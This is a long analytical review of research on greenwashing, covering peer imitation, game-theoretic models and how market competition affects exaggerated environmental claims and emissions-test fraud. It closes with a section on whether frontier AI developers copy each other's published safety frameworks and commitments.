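An environmental commitment might be sincere among the first companies to make it and empty among those that follow. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, tested this with Climate Challenge, a programme in which US electric utilities agreed with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gases, which the industry hoped would help it avoid compulsory limits. Each utility set its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. Joining was an easy way to look responsible, because the department didn't penalise utilities that fell short and any utility could leave when it liked.

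The study covers 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 joined the programme at an official ceremony with Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Utilities that stayed out risked bad publicity. Nine months after the ceremony, a non-profit group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined. Latecomers had less reason to make an effort, because the programme already looked successful without them. In October 1996 the department announced that participants had committed to cuts of more than 44 million metric tons of carbon equivalent.

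Utilities that joined differed from those that didn't, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or never. They based this on traits such as its size, its spending on pollution controls and the environmental voting record of its state's members of Congress. They then used these probabilities to explain each utility's carbon dioxide emissions per megawatt-hour of electricity from 1996 to 2000. The table shows the estimated differences from utilities that never joined.

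| Group | Utilities | Difference in emissions (tons per megawatt-hour) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiners | 62 | −0.486 | 0.180 |
| Late joiners | 21 | 0.194 | 0.223 |
| All participants | 83 | −0.055 | 0.152 |

Early joiners had significantly lower emissions than utilities that never joined the programme, but late joiners did not. There were so few late joiners that the estimate for them is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.24 tons lower to 0.63 tons higher. Participants as a whole did not have significantly different emissions from non-participants. Before joining, late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than utilities that never joined.

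The size of the early joiners' effect is hard to interpret. The paper's example is a utility that emits 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996, joins early, and emits 0.204 tons in 2000. That would be a cut of about 70%, but the paper gives the relative decrease for early joiners as 14.1%. The model compares levels of emissions and has no term for a utility's emissions before the programme, so some early joiners may have been cleaner from the start, even though the model accounts for their fuel mix and their spending on pollution controls.

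Late joiners also had less time to act before the data end in 2000. Utilities signed 18 agreements after the ceremony, ten of them in 1997 or 1998. A utility can hardly replace a coal plant in two years, so some late joiners may have been slow rather than insincere.

Delmas and Montes-Sancho cite research that found a similar pattern in hospitals, where early adopters of quality-management methods wanted efficiency and later ones wanted legitimacy. In Climate Challenge, however, early joiners were under more outside pressure than late joiners. They were larger sellers in their states, they depended more on regulators, and more of them belonged to the trade association that had helped to create the programme. Pressure seems to have produced action when it came with scrutiny, while the late joiners mainly had a reason to be listed as participants.

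### How imitation can raise or lower greenwashing

If greenwashing is contagious, a company that stops should lead others to exaggerate less, and the fall in greenwashing around certified green factories fits this. It matters which company the others copy. An industry will probably greenwash more if its most admired company inflates its reports, and may greenwash less if that company has just rebuilt its plant.

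Weak rules may lead companies to copy both greenwashing and good examples more. Chen and colleagues found that greenwashing spread more where legal enforcement was lax, and *绿色标杆如何“以点带面”抑制企业“漂绿”行为* found that the example of a green factory did more to curb greenwashing where environmental regulation was weak. Companies with little official guidance may watch each other more closely.

A second question is whether anyone can check the claims. Fang, He and Feng (2026), in *Does Peer Imitation in ESG Disclosure Curb or Exacerbate Greenwashing?*, approach the problem with regressions and an evolutionary game, a model in which companies gradually switch to whichever strategy pays better. An invented example shows how such a model can give either answer. Suppose that inflating a report earns a cement maker an extra 6 million yuan and that exposure costs it 10 million. Exposure is less likely when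 many companies inflate, because journalists and inspectors can't pursue them all:

chance of exposure = 0.8 − 0.4 × share of companies that inflate

gain from inflating = 6 − 10 × chance of exposure = 4 × share − 2

Companies in this model copy whichever strategy is more profitable, and inflating their claims is profitable only if more than half the industry already does it. If 60% of companies inflate, each gains 0.4 million yuan by doing so, and others join them. The gain grows as they join, until the whole industry inflates. If only 40% inflate, each loses 0.4 million yuan, and companies give it up until none still does it. Now suppose that better inspection raises the chance of exposure by 0.1, whatever the share of companies inflating. The gain in millions of yuan becomes 4 × share − 3, so at 60% each inflating company loses 0.6 million yuan, and eventually every company stops inflating.

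There is some evidence that checking also matters in practice. Zhang, Wang and Song (2026) found in *政府环境监管的双重绿色效应* that government environmental supervision reduced greenwashing among Chinese listed companies and increased their real environmental efforts.

Where nobody can check them, inflated claims might do harm even if no rival copies them. *The Spillover Effects of Peer AI Rinsing on Corporate Green Innovation* (2026), a preprint, hypothesizes that companies that exaggerate their use of artificial intelligence take customers and profits from honest competitors, which then produce fewer green patents. The same could apply to green claims. An honest company that lost sales might cut its environmental spending, which would widen the gap between its claims and its performance even if its report stayed the same.

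Companies may also act on their claims later. Hu and colleagues left open whether copied disclosure leads to real environmental investment. *The Peer Effect of Corporate ESG Information Disclosure and High-quality Development* (2025) partly addresses this question using data on Chinese companies from 2011 to 2021. It found that companies copied ESG disclosure both within industries, mainly because of competition, and within regions, mainly to obtain information. Only copying within industries was associated with better "high-quality development", a Chinese policy term for growth that is efficient and sustainable as well as fast. This hints that competitors sometimes act on the claims they copy, although a company can be better run without being cleaner.

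### How far the Chinese evidence applies elsewhere

Several of these studies use companies listed in mainland China over nearly the same years, so they do not independently confirm one another. Their data cover the same national events, such as China's adoption of carbon emissions targets in 2020. *Digital Ripples in Industries* left out the years 2020 to 2022 because of the pandemic, and its main result held, which suggests that neither the pandemic nor the new targets produced it.

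The Chinese state is also an unusually powerful common influence on the companies in the data. It certifies the green factories, selects the pilot companies, grants environmental subsidies and owns many of the companies. Companies might respond much less to green benchmarks where the government has fewer ways to reward them.

The evidence from US utilities has a different limitation. Unlike a shampoo maker, the utilities needed regulators to approve their prices and new plants, which gave the early joiners a reason to act on their promises.

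## Does competition raise or lower greenwashing?

A company that is losing sales to a rival has more to gain from a flattering claim, but the rival has more to gain from exposing it. The evidence on copying doesn't show which effect is stronger. Evidence that US companies copy each other's corporate social responsibility is clearest among close product rivals, and companies in highly competitive Chinese industries greenwash to hold their position. But a competitive market could still contain less exaggeration if rivals expose most of it.

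### A game in which greenwashing limits itself

*Why do firms choose to greenwash* (Ille and Sanchez Carrera, 2025) uses an evolutionary game to model an industry in which greenwashing spreads because it is profitable, but becomes riskier as more firms do it.

Each company chooses one of three strategies. A green company invests in cleaner production, a brown company doesn't, and a greenwashing company pretends to have invested. All start from the same baseline profit, φ, and the other quantities are shares of that profit. The premium that customers and investors pay for greenness is σ, the cost of real greening is c, the cost of pretending is μ, which is always less than c, and the loss to a greenwashing company if the public catches it is ρ. The last column uses φ = 100, σ = 0.8, c = 0.6, μ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1.

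| Strategy | Average profit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green | φ × (1 + σ − c) | 120 |
| Brown | φ | 100 |
| Greenwashing, undetected | φ × (1 + σ − μ) | 140 |
| Greenwashing, detected | φ × (1 − ρ) | 90 |

The chance of detection depends on how many of the companies that look green are pretending. Brown companies don't count, because they make no claims. In the version of the model that Ille and Sanchez Carrera solve exactly, the chance is:

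chance of detection = greenwashers / (greenwashers + green companies) − ν

Here ν is the effectiveness of the disguise, and the chance can't fall below zero. In an example that Ille and Sanchez Carrera give, ν is 0.3. Suppose half the companies greenwash and half are green. The chance of detection is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so a greenwasher expects 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 90 = 130. That beats the 120 from being green, and some green companies switch. If 90% greenwash, the chance is 0.6 and the expected profit is only 110, so some of them turn green. The two strategies earn the same when 70% of companies greenwash, and the industry settles there. The general formula is:

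share that greenwashes = ν + (c − μ) / (σ − μ + ρ)

A simpler, invented example shows the same logic. Suppose real greening costs a cement maker 4 million yuan, pretending costs nothing, and a company that the public catches loses 20 million, including the premium it was earning. The chance of detection is half the share of companies that greenwash, so a greenwasher's expected loss is 10 million × share. At a share of 30% it expects to lose 3 million, which is less than the cost of greening, so more companies greenwash. At 50% it expects to lose 5 million, so some stop. The share settles at 40%, where the expected loss equals the cost of greening.

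Greenwashing is self-limiting here only because detection becomes more likely as it spreads. Ille and Sanchez Carrera argue that repeated scandals erode trust and invite scrutiny. That seems reasonable for journalists and customers, but it is less obvious for an inspectorate with a fixed budget. If inspectors can't keep up, the whole industry may end up greenwashing, as in the earlier example of inflated reports.

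Ille and Sanchez Carrera also say that greenwashing becomes more attractive as rivals adopt it. In the basic model, this is true only in the sense that other companies have more profitable greenwashers to observe and copy. The payoff never improves, because each new greenwasher lowers the expected profit of the others.

### What shifts the balance

The formula shows which changes matter most. Each row below starts from the 70% example and changes one quantity by 0.1.

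| Change | Share that greenwashes |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| Higher premium for greenness (σ = 0.9) | 63% |
| Larger loss on detection (ρ = 0.2) | 63% |
| Less effective disguise (ν = 0.2) | 60% |
| More expensive pretending (μ = 0.5) | 55% |
| Cheaper real greening (c = 0.5) | 50% |

In this example, making it cheaper to go green works best, and raising the penalty has about half the effect of raising the cost of pretending to be green. Ille and Sanchez Carrera similarly conclude that obstacles to pretending can do more than penalties or a higher premium.

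When the premium doesn't cover the cost of greening, no company stays green. The industry ends up either entirely brown or entirely greenwashing, depending on how hard greenwashing is to detect. A higher premium can then do harm by making greenwashing more profitable than being brown. For example, when ν is 0.4 and the premium is 0.5, a greenwasher's chance of detection is 0.6, because every company that claims to be green is pretending. Its expected payoff is 0.4 × 110 + 0.6 × 90 = 98, less than the 100 from being brown. If the premium rises to 0.58, still below the cost of greening, the expected payoff rises to about 101, and the whole industry starts to greenwash.

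The model has no term for the strength of competition, but competition might plausibly reduce the premium, because green companies would undercut each other. In the 70% example, the share of greenwashers rises to 80% when the premium falls to 0.7, and to about 93% at 0.62. Below 0.6, going green is no longer profitable, and every company is openly brown. On these numbers, competition first increases greenwashing and then ends it.

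### Companies that watch only their neighbours

Ille and Sanchez Carrera then simulate 2,690 companies on a grid, where each company compares itself only with its neighbours. Almost all start brown. A green company considers greenwashing only if its most profitable neighbour does it. The chance that it switches rises with the profit it is missing and with the number of greenwashing neighbours relative to green ones over recent periods. The basic model lacks this second effect, in which greenwashing directly makes rivals more likely to greenwash.

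Even so, more companies stay green in the simulation than the formula predicts. With a premium of 0.75 and a disguise of 0.5, the formula gives a green share of about 5.5%, but the simulation settles at roughly a third. Greenwashing spreads quickly at first, but then the public becomes suspicious and greenwashers' profits fall. Small clusters of green companies survive this period and then expand.

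Ille and Sanchez Carrera conclude that dividing a market into segments protects green companies while they are getting started. This is weak support for the idea that competition raises greenwashing, because the segments determine which companies a firm can copy, not how many companies sell to the same customers.

They also let the cost of greening fall with experience, to as little as half its original level, and let greenwashers get better at disguise the longer they go undetected. Every company then turns green if the premium at least covers the original cost; otherwise all stay brown. This result comes partly from assuming that detection wipes out everything a greenwasher has learned about disguise, while a green company keeps most of its savings even if it lapses for a period.

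In the simulations, longer punishments reduced greenwashing when the premium was low, but the companies that stopped greenwashing became brown. When the premium was 0.65 or more, longer punishments had almost no effect.

### One owner or two rivals

Boffa, De Bortoli and Nicolodi (2026), in *Green and guilty*, compare market structures directly. One market has a single company selling two products, and the other has two companies selling one each. Customers care about a product's environmental quality but can't observe it exactly, so what they perceive lies somewhere between the truth and the company's message:

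perceived quality = (1 − s) × message + s × true quality

Here s is the customers' sophistication, from 0 for those who believe everything to 1 for those who see through it all. Greenwashing is the message minus the true quality. Both real quality and greenwashing cost money, and each extra unit costs more than the last. In every market structure, the company's best choice is:

greenwashing = (1 − s) × (cost of real quality / cost of greenwashing) × true quality

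Companies that invest more therefore also exaggerate more. Either activity raises sales, and higher sales make the other more worthwhile.

The effect of competition on greenwashing depends on whether the products are substitutes, such as two brands of cement, or complements, such as cement and sand. The invented example below uses moderately strong substitutes or complements, with s set to 0.5, baseline demand to 10 and the cost parameters to 1.

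| Market | Substitutes: true quality | Substitutes: greenwashing | Complements: true quality | Complements: greenwashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, both products | 2.1 | 1.1 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Two rivals choosing quantities | 2.7 | 1.3 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Two rivals choosing prices | 3.1 | 1.5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

When products are substitutes, competition raises both greenwashing and real investment, and it raises them most when the rivals compete on price. A company that owns both brands gains less from making one look greener, because some of the new buyers come from its other brand. When products are complements, such as cement and sand, making one look greener also helps sell the other. Separate companies ignore that benefit to each other, so they greenwash and invest less than a single owner would.

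Competition doesn't change the ratio of greenwashing to real quality, which is 0.5 in every row. Whether competition makes companies less honest therefore depends on the measure. The difference between promotional language and real action would rise with competition between similar products, while their ratio would stay the same.

The model also implies that educating customers, which makes them harder to fool, reduces real investment as well as greenwashing. Boffa and colleagues recommend combining measures against greenwashing with stricter rules on environmental quality. All companies in the model are identical and the public never catches or punishes any of them, so the model leaves out honest companies that want to distinguish themselves from dishonest ones.

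*Greenwashing Under Competition* models two companies, one that cares about social responsibility for its own sake and one that cares only about profit. The profit-driven company can greenwash through messages, by advertising its responsibility, or through actions, by paying for visible good works. A cement maker that plants trees around its headquarters purely as marketing would be greenwashing through actions. Customers try to work out which company is which from what they can see.

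The responsible company can respond by spending more than it otherwise would. Suppose Cedar, a dirty cement maker, would gain 5 million yuan from looking responsible. If Birch, a responsible competitor, puts up solar panels for 3 million, Cedar will copy it. If Birch spends 6 million, Cedar would lose money by copying, so it won't, and customers can tell the two apart.

*Greenwashing Under Competition* considers a profit-seeking company and a responsible one. The profit-seeking company greenwashes when advertising strongly influences customers. When the influence is moderate, the responsible company overspends to deter greenwashing, and when it is weak, the two companies behave differently without any deterrent. Competition matters most when customers can find out little about real conduct. In that case, greenwashing persists under weak competition, but the responsible company prevents it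 by overspending when competition is strong. This is probably because the responsible company has more customers to lose to a successful imitator when the two products are close substitutes.

Stronger competition between similar products raises greenwashing in *Green and guilty* but can eliminate it in *Greenwashing Under Competition*. It can do so only if at least one company is willing to pay to be believed, and can do this through an action too expensive for the others to fake.

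### How to measure competition

The most common measure of competition is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares. If four cement makers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The index would be 0.10 for ten equal companies and 1 for a monopoly, so a lower figure suggests more competition.

The index can mislead if the market is defined wrongly. Cement is expensive to transport, so a country could have a hundred producers and a very low index while most builders have only one supplier within reach. Researchers also often calculate the index from listed domestic companies alone, so an American company that is the only US maker of a product but competes with ten importers would look like a monopolist.

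Import penetration corrects for this. It divides imports by domestic production plus imports minus exports. If a country produces 80 million tons, imports 30 million and exports 10 million, its import penetration is 30 / (80 + 30 − 10) = 30%.

Measures of product similarity instead estimate how easily a buyer could switch. Hoberg and Phillips's product-based lists are one example, and a study of carmakers counted the similar models available to a buyer. For a local service, the number of competitors within walking distance may be an even better measure. These measures can identify a company's real rivals, but they reveal little about how hard those rivals compete.

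Greenwashing may also affect all of these figures. A company that greenwashes successfully may win customers and make its market more concentrated, so a link between concentration and greenwashing wouldn't show that weak competition caused the greenwashing. Flammer (2015) points out in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility* that companies may also use CSR to keep new competitors out.

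Tariff cuts help researchers study the effects of competition because governments rarely base them on how responsible companies are. A cut makes imports cheaper and suddenly exposes domestic companies to more foreign competition, so researchers can compare companies before and after it. The results may not apply to competition between domestic companies, which share the same laws and local reputation.

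### Tariff cuts and real conduct

Flammer studied 34 large tariff cuts in US manufacturing between 1992 and 1998, counting a cut as large if it was at least three times the industry's average yearly change. On average the tariff halved, from 2.6% to 1.3%, which is close to the effect of the 1989 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States. After the cuts, the affected companies were 38% more likely to mention increasing competition in their annual reports, compared with 7% for similar companies in other industries.

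Flammer matched each of 254 affected companies with an unaffected one in the same broad sector that had similar size, profitability, debt, cash, market valuation and CSR. Flammer measured CSR as the number of strengths that the rating agency KLD credited to a company. Over the three years after a cut, the affected companies gained 0.3 to 0.4 more strengths than their matches, equal to 18% to 23% of their earlier average of 1.75. The two groups had followed almost identical paths for five years before the cuts.

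Flammer interprets the rise as an attempt to stand out from cheaper foreign competitors, which have weaker ties to American customers and workers. The effect was larger among companies that sell to consumers, who pay more attention to CSR than industrial buyers do. But most of it had nothing to do with the environment:

| Type of strength | Additional strengths after a tariff cut |
|---|---|
| Employees | 0.173 |
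| Customers | 0.134 |
| Environment | 0.057 |
| Society at large | 0.001 |

The environmental gain is statistically significant but makes up only about a sixth of the total. The study also counts good deeds but not harms, so a company could gain an environmental strength while polluting more.

Flammer's result therefore suggests that competition makes companies do more, or at least appear to do more, for employees and customers. It doesn't measure whether their claims became more accurate. Flammer found similar results after accounting for changes in advertising spending, so KLD's analysts probably weren't just responding to more advertising. Companies' own reports could still have influenced their ratings.

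*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* reaches a similar conclusion from competition laws in 48 countries and company data from 2002 to 2015. Stronger competition led companies to increase their CSR, and more so where social norms favour it. In China, however, *Does Market Competition Dampen Environmental Performance* finds that companies facing more competition perform worse on the environment, and concludes that they largely can't escape competition by being greener.

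These findings are compatible if customers' willingness to pay varies between countries. In Ille and Sanchez Carrera's model, greening spreads only where the premium customers pay covers its cost. The Chinese result also covers only the environment, where Flammer found little improvement. If competition leads companies to spend less on the environment while they keep making the same claims, those claims become less accurate.

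Dishonest competitors could have the same effect if they take customers from honest ones, as the 2026 preprint on exaggerated AI claims hypothesizes. This requires competition, because a company can't lose customers to a firm that sells something else.

### Direct tests of greenwashing

Arouri, El Ghoul and Gomes (2021), in *Greenwashing and product market competition*, studied greenwashing in 324 US companies from 2005 to 2015. They found that competition reduced greenwashing, but that the effect depended on a company's environmental costs. Competition led companies with high costs to disclose more reliable and material information.

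This makes sense if competitors and customers examine heavy polluters more closely. A cement maker's emissions matter to builders with climate targets, so a competitor with a cleaner kiln has good reason to mention them. Few customers would leave a software supplier over the electricity its offices use, so competition gives the supplier little reason to be more candid.

Arouri and colleagues' measure could also produce part of this pattern. A heavy polluter can sharply improve its selective disclosure score by publishing only its greenhouse gas emissions, even if its advertising is as misleading as before. The disclosure is still useful, because emissions are often the most important figure.

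*“Supervision” or “Collusion”* (2025) examines industrial clusters in China, using 1,213 listed companies from 2009 to 2019. It distinguishes cities that specialise in a company's own industry from cities with a wide mix of other industries. Specialisation is the industry's share of the city's jobs divided by its share of the country's jobs. If cement provides 5% of a city's jobs and 1% of the country's, the city's specialisation in cement is 5.

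Companies greenwashed less in specialised cities and more in diverse ones. The study's explanation is that companies in the same industry compete for the same local resources and can check each other's claims. A cement maker can tell whether a rival nearby has really installed a new filter, and benefits if customers learn that it hasn't. Companies in different industries are more likely to be each other's suppliers and customers. A scandal at one could hurt its partners, so they have a reason to keep quiet about its false claims.

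The effects look small. According to the study, a 1% increase in specialisation reduces greenwashing by 0.18%, and a 1% increase in diversity raises it by 1.02%. Percentage changes make little sense for a greenwashing score that can be zero or negative, so these are probably changes in points. If so, a city where an industry's share of jobs is twice the national average would have scores only 0.18 points lower than a city at the average, compared with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

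To check whether clusters cause the difference, the researchers used instruments based on cities' populations in 1984, combined with how rugged the land is or whether a railway had opened in 1933, and the results held. But a city that was large and well connected decades ago probably has more journalists, richer customers and stronger regulators today, all of which could affect greenwashing directly. A separate test that controlled for income, education and carbon emissions also supported the findings.

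There is weaker evidence that competition explains why companies in specialised cities greenwash less. The researchers showed that specialised cities have less concentrated local industries, which is almost true by definition, since a specialised city tends to have more companies in the same industry. They didn't test whether companies in less concentrated local industries greenwash less, and relied on earlier research for that. Companies in specialised cities might also greenwash less because local regulators know the industry well. This would fit the finding that specialisation reduced greenwashing more where city governments wrote more about the environment.

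The study's result seems to conflict with the finding that companies in highly competitive Chinese industries greenwash to keep their market position. Distance may explain the difference. Pressure from distant rivals gives a company a reason to exaggerate, but those rivals are unlikely to notice because they can't check its claims as local rivals can.

### When the customer wants the false claim

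New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars, which private garages carry out. A pass certifies that a car is clean enough to drive, so a garage that passes a dirty car is making a false environmental claim on the owner's behalf. The owner benefits, and everyone who breathes the air is harmed by the pollution. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages can't compete on price.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. They found that one more competitor within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7% of cars failed, this amounts to passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. With controls for each car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood, the figure was 0.09 points. The first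 competitor had roughly three times the effect of an average one.

A higher pass rate could also mean that competing garages do better repairs, so Bennett and colleagues looked for patterns that only cheating would explain. A garage can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but the computer then lists some sensors as not ready. The test allowed two unready sensors in cars built before 2001 and only one in newer cars, which made older cars easier to pass dishonestly.

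| Tests | Effect of one more nearby competitor on the pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars built before 2001 | 0.25 |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Established facilities | 0.07 |
| Facilities open for a year or less | 0.29 |

The effect appears only in older cars, which are easier to cheat on. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for any kind of leniency, so this pattern is imperfect evidence. But facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police departments and utilities, have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Owners of luxury cars, who are less likely to switch garages, didn't benefit from competition either.

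New facilities responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Most new facilities closed within two years, so they had little to lose from a suspended licence and needed customers quickly. Bennett and colleagues also found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year.

Companies that check or rate other companies' environmental claims could face similar pressure if the companies they check pay them and can switch to a competitor. Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that bond ratings, which the issuing companies pay for, rose after a third rating agency entered the market. Suppliers whose customers have green targets may be in a similar position, because a supplier that refuses to write a reassuring report could lose the contract to one that will.

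Carmakers also seem to cheat more on emissions when competition is stronger. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found this pattern by combining data on cars' actual emissions with each maker's market share and the number of similar models. Volkswagen had installed devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran. Buyers choosing between similar cars notice the price and the engine's power but can't see the emissions, so a competitor has little hope of winning customers by being honest about them.

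### When competition helps and when it harms

Competition is most likely to reduce greenwashing when competitors can check each other's claims and customers care whether those claims are true. That fits the heavy polluters in Arouri and colleagues' study and the specialised Chinese cities. It also helps if at least one company has paid for real improvements, because it can expose a rival's greenwashing or spend more than the rival is willing to match. Without such a company, everyone in the industry may prefer that nobody checks their claims.

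Competition is most likely to increase greenwashing when customers want the false claim, as in the New York garages, or when buyers can't tell whether a company has really improved and real improvements cost more than they earn. Where claims are hard to check, having more competitors increases the pressure to exaggerate without increasing the risk. New companies with no reputation to protect add to the problem.

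The evidence is not equally strong in both directions. Bennett and colleagues have by far the most data and several good tests for cheating, but they studied a market with fixed prices and customers who benefit from fraud. Arouri and colleagues studied companies' own environmental disclosures, but their comparison of more and less competitive markets leaves more room for other explanations.

A better test would combine Flammer's method with a measure of selective disclosure, comparing companies' reports before and after a sudden increase in competition. The tariff cuts Flammer used are too old, because the last large one came in 1998 and the main studies of selective disclosure begin in 2004 or later. Researchers would need a more recent change in trade policy that made some industries more competitive and did not affect similar ones.

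## Are AI developers copying each other's safety commitments?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, seem to copy some of each other's safety commitments. But a shared deadline explains when most of them first published a safety policy. The clearest case of copying came in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same within hours. OpenAI's first arrangements were narrower than Altman had promised.

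### Frameworks, system cards and safety-washing

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it adds in response. For example, if a developer tests whether a model could help someone with no scientific training make a biological weapon, the framework sets in advance how much help is too much. If a model crosses that threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as blocking certain answers or better protecting the model's files against theft. Like a net-zero pledge, a framework is a promise about future conduct, but the developer may have to act on it within months.

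A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Like an environmental report, it covers what the company says it has already done.

Safety-washing means overstating how much an action makes AI safer. As with greenwashing, a company can do it without making a false statement, for example by describing at length the tests a model passed and omitting those nobody ran. Outsiders have less evidence to check these claims against than they have for a cement maker's environmental claims, because there is no public register like those for emissions and fines, and most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers.

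Frameworks are the best of these documents for testing whether developers imitate each other, because each developer's first framework has a known publication date that can be compared with the dates of events that affected all the developers.

### Which frameworks came before a shared trigger

| Date | First framework | Event affecting several developers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | | Voluntary commitments to the White House |
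| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | |
| November 2023 | | Bletchley summit in Britain |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Seoul summit, days later |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (a draft) | Paris summit, the deadline agreed in Seoul |
| July 2025 | | European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI |
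| September 2025 | | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 |

The White House commitments of 2023 covered testing before release and public reporting on what models can do. They did not require thresholds or a plan for when a model crosses one, so they don't explain why Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy two months later. Anthropic describes it as the first policy of its kind, so it cannot be a copy of a rival's.

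OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic published its own, but the dates don't show whether OpenAI copied Anthropic. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, which took place between the two publications, and OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy. OpenAI may have reacted to Anthropic within weeks, or both companies may have been developing the idea at the same time.

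Google DeepMind is a weaker candidate for copying. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Google DeepMind was one of three companies with a detailed policy before the Seoul summit. But it published that policy only days before the summit, where Google and fifteen other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Governments and companies prepare such agreements in advance, so Google probably knew about the commitments when it published.

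The four frameworks published in February 2025 are the weakest evidence about copying. Companies that signed in Seoul had promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all did so in the days around it. If they had mainly been reacting to one another, their publication dates would probably have been spread over months. They may still have signed in Seoul because their rivals were signing, but the first sixteen companies joined at the same summit, so the order of signatures can't show whether they did, which is another case of the reflection problem.

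Anthropic's framework was the first of the seven, and four others met a deadline. Copying could explain much of the timing of only the remaining two, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's.

The European code and the California law came after all seven, so they can't have prompted the first versions unless companies were anticipating them, but they matter a great deal for later versions. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Lawfare reports that it and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. The existence of a framework at such a company is therefore no longer evidence of imitation.

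*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that legislation now uses the early frameworks as a source and point of reference. A practice that one company started, and that others may have copied voluntarily, has become a legal duty for the largest companies. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this is a shift from mimetic to coercive pressure.

### What shared wording shows

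METR has updated its comparison several times and lists a December 2025 edition. The frameworks have very similar structures. Companies say which threats they cover, how they will evaluate their models, and which security measures, limits on use and accountability practices they will apply. Under the three earliest policies, companies typically test a model during training and both before and after release. All three companies also said they would explore oversight by third parties or boards.

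This is poor evidence of copying, partly because METR set out to list common elements, and such a list can't show how much the frameworks differ. To measure similarity, a researcher would need to count the differences too, as the study of European shareholder letters did.

The frameworks also have a common source. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that METR introduced the concept in 2023. Two developers that followed METR's thinking would produce similar policies even if neither had read the other's. This is closer to normative pressure than to imitation. The Seoul commitments were a second common source for frameworks published after May 2024, because they set out what a framework should contain.

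Developers use different labels. Anthropic assigned models to "AI Safety Levels", based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. OpenAI graded risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels". Developers seem willing to share a structure but avoid each other's vocabulary. Counting shared phrases would therefore miss some imitation, as comparing the topics of chief executives' letters probably did.

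Better evidence of copying would be an unusual detail that appears in one company's policy and later in a rival's, but not in a government text or METR's guidance. The framework comparison has no clear example of this, though the pledges of September 2026 do.

### Did the signatories keep their word?

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, sixteen at first and four afterwards. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that twelve of them had published a framework. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which published a framework only for AI that runs on devices.

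More companies therefore committed to publishing than actually published. Those that fell behind on publishing include three Chinese companies, which answer to a different government and may feel less pressure from American rivals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates both published.

Publishing a framework is only the easiest part of keeping the promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. It supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons that readers can check.

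The scores use fixed criteria, so they avoid the main flaw of the standardised greenwashing gap. If all twelve frameworks left out who has the authority to stop a release, all twelve would lose points. The method can therefore reveal omissions that developers share, including copied ones.

The scores, however, are based on what companies write. A developer could earn a high score for a detailed framework and then ignore it, or study the criteria and raise its score without changing how it trains its models. Someone has to look inside the company to find out whether it follows its policy.

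METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of the danger that AI might take over much of the work of developing AI. METR read a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of 15 July, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

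The disagreement is mild, since METR did not claim that the models had definitely crossed the threshold. It still exposes a weakness that scoring the text could not detect. A framework can state a threshold clearly and still leave plenty of room to argue about whether a particular model has reached it, and the company that judges first has a commercial interest in the answer.

### Altman's reply to Amodei

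Amodei wants rivals to copy Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes his strategy of getting AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". The essay, published on 12 September, argues that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. It also commits Anthropic to bringing outside evaluators into the company, whatever its rivals do.

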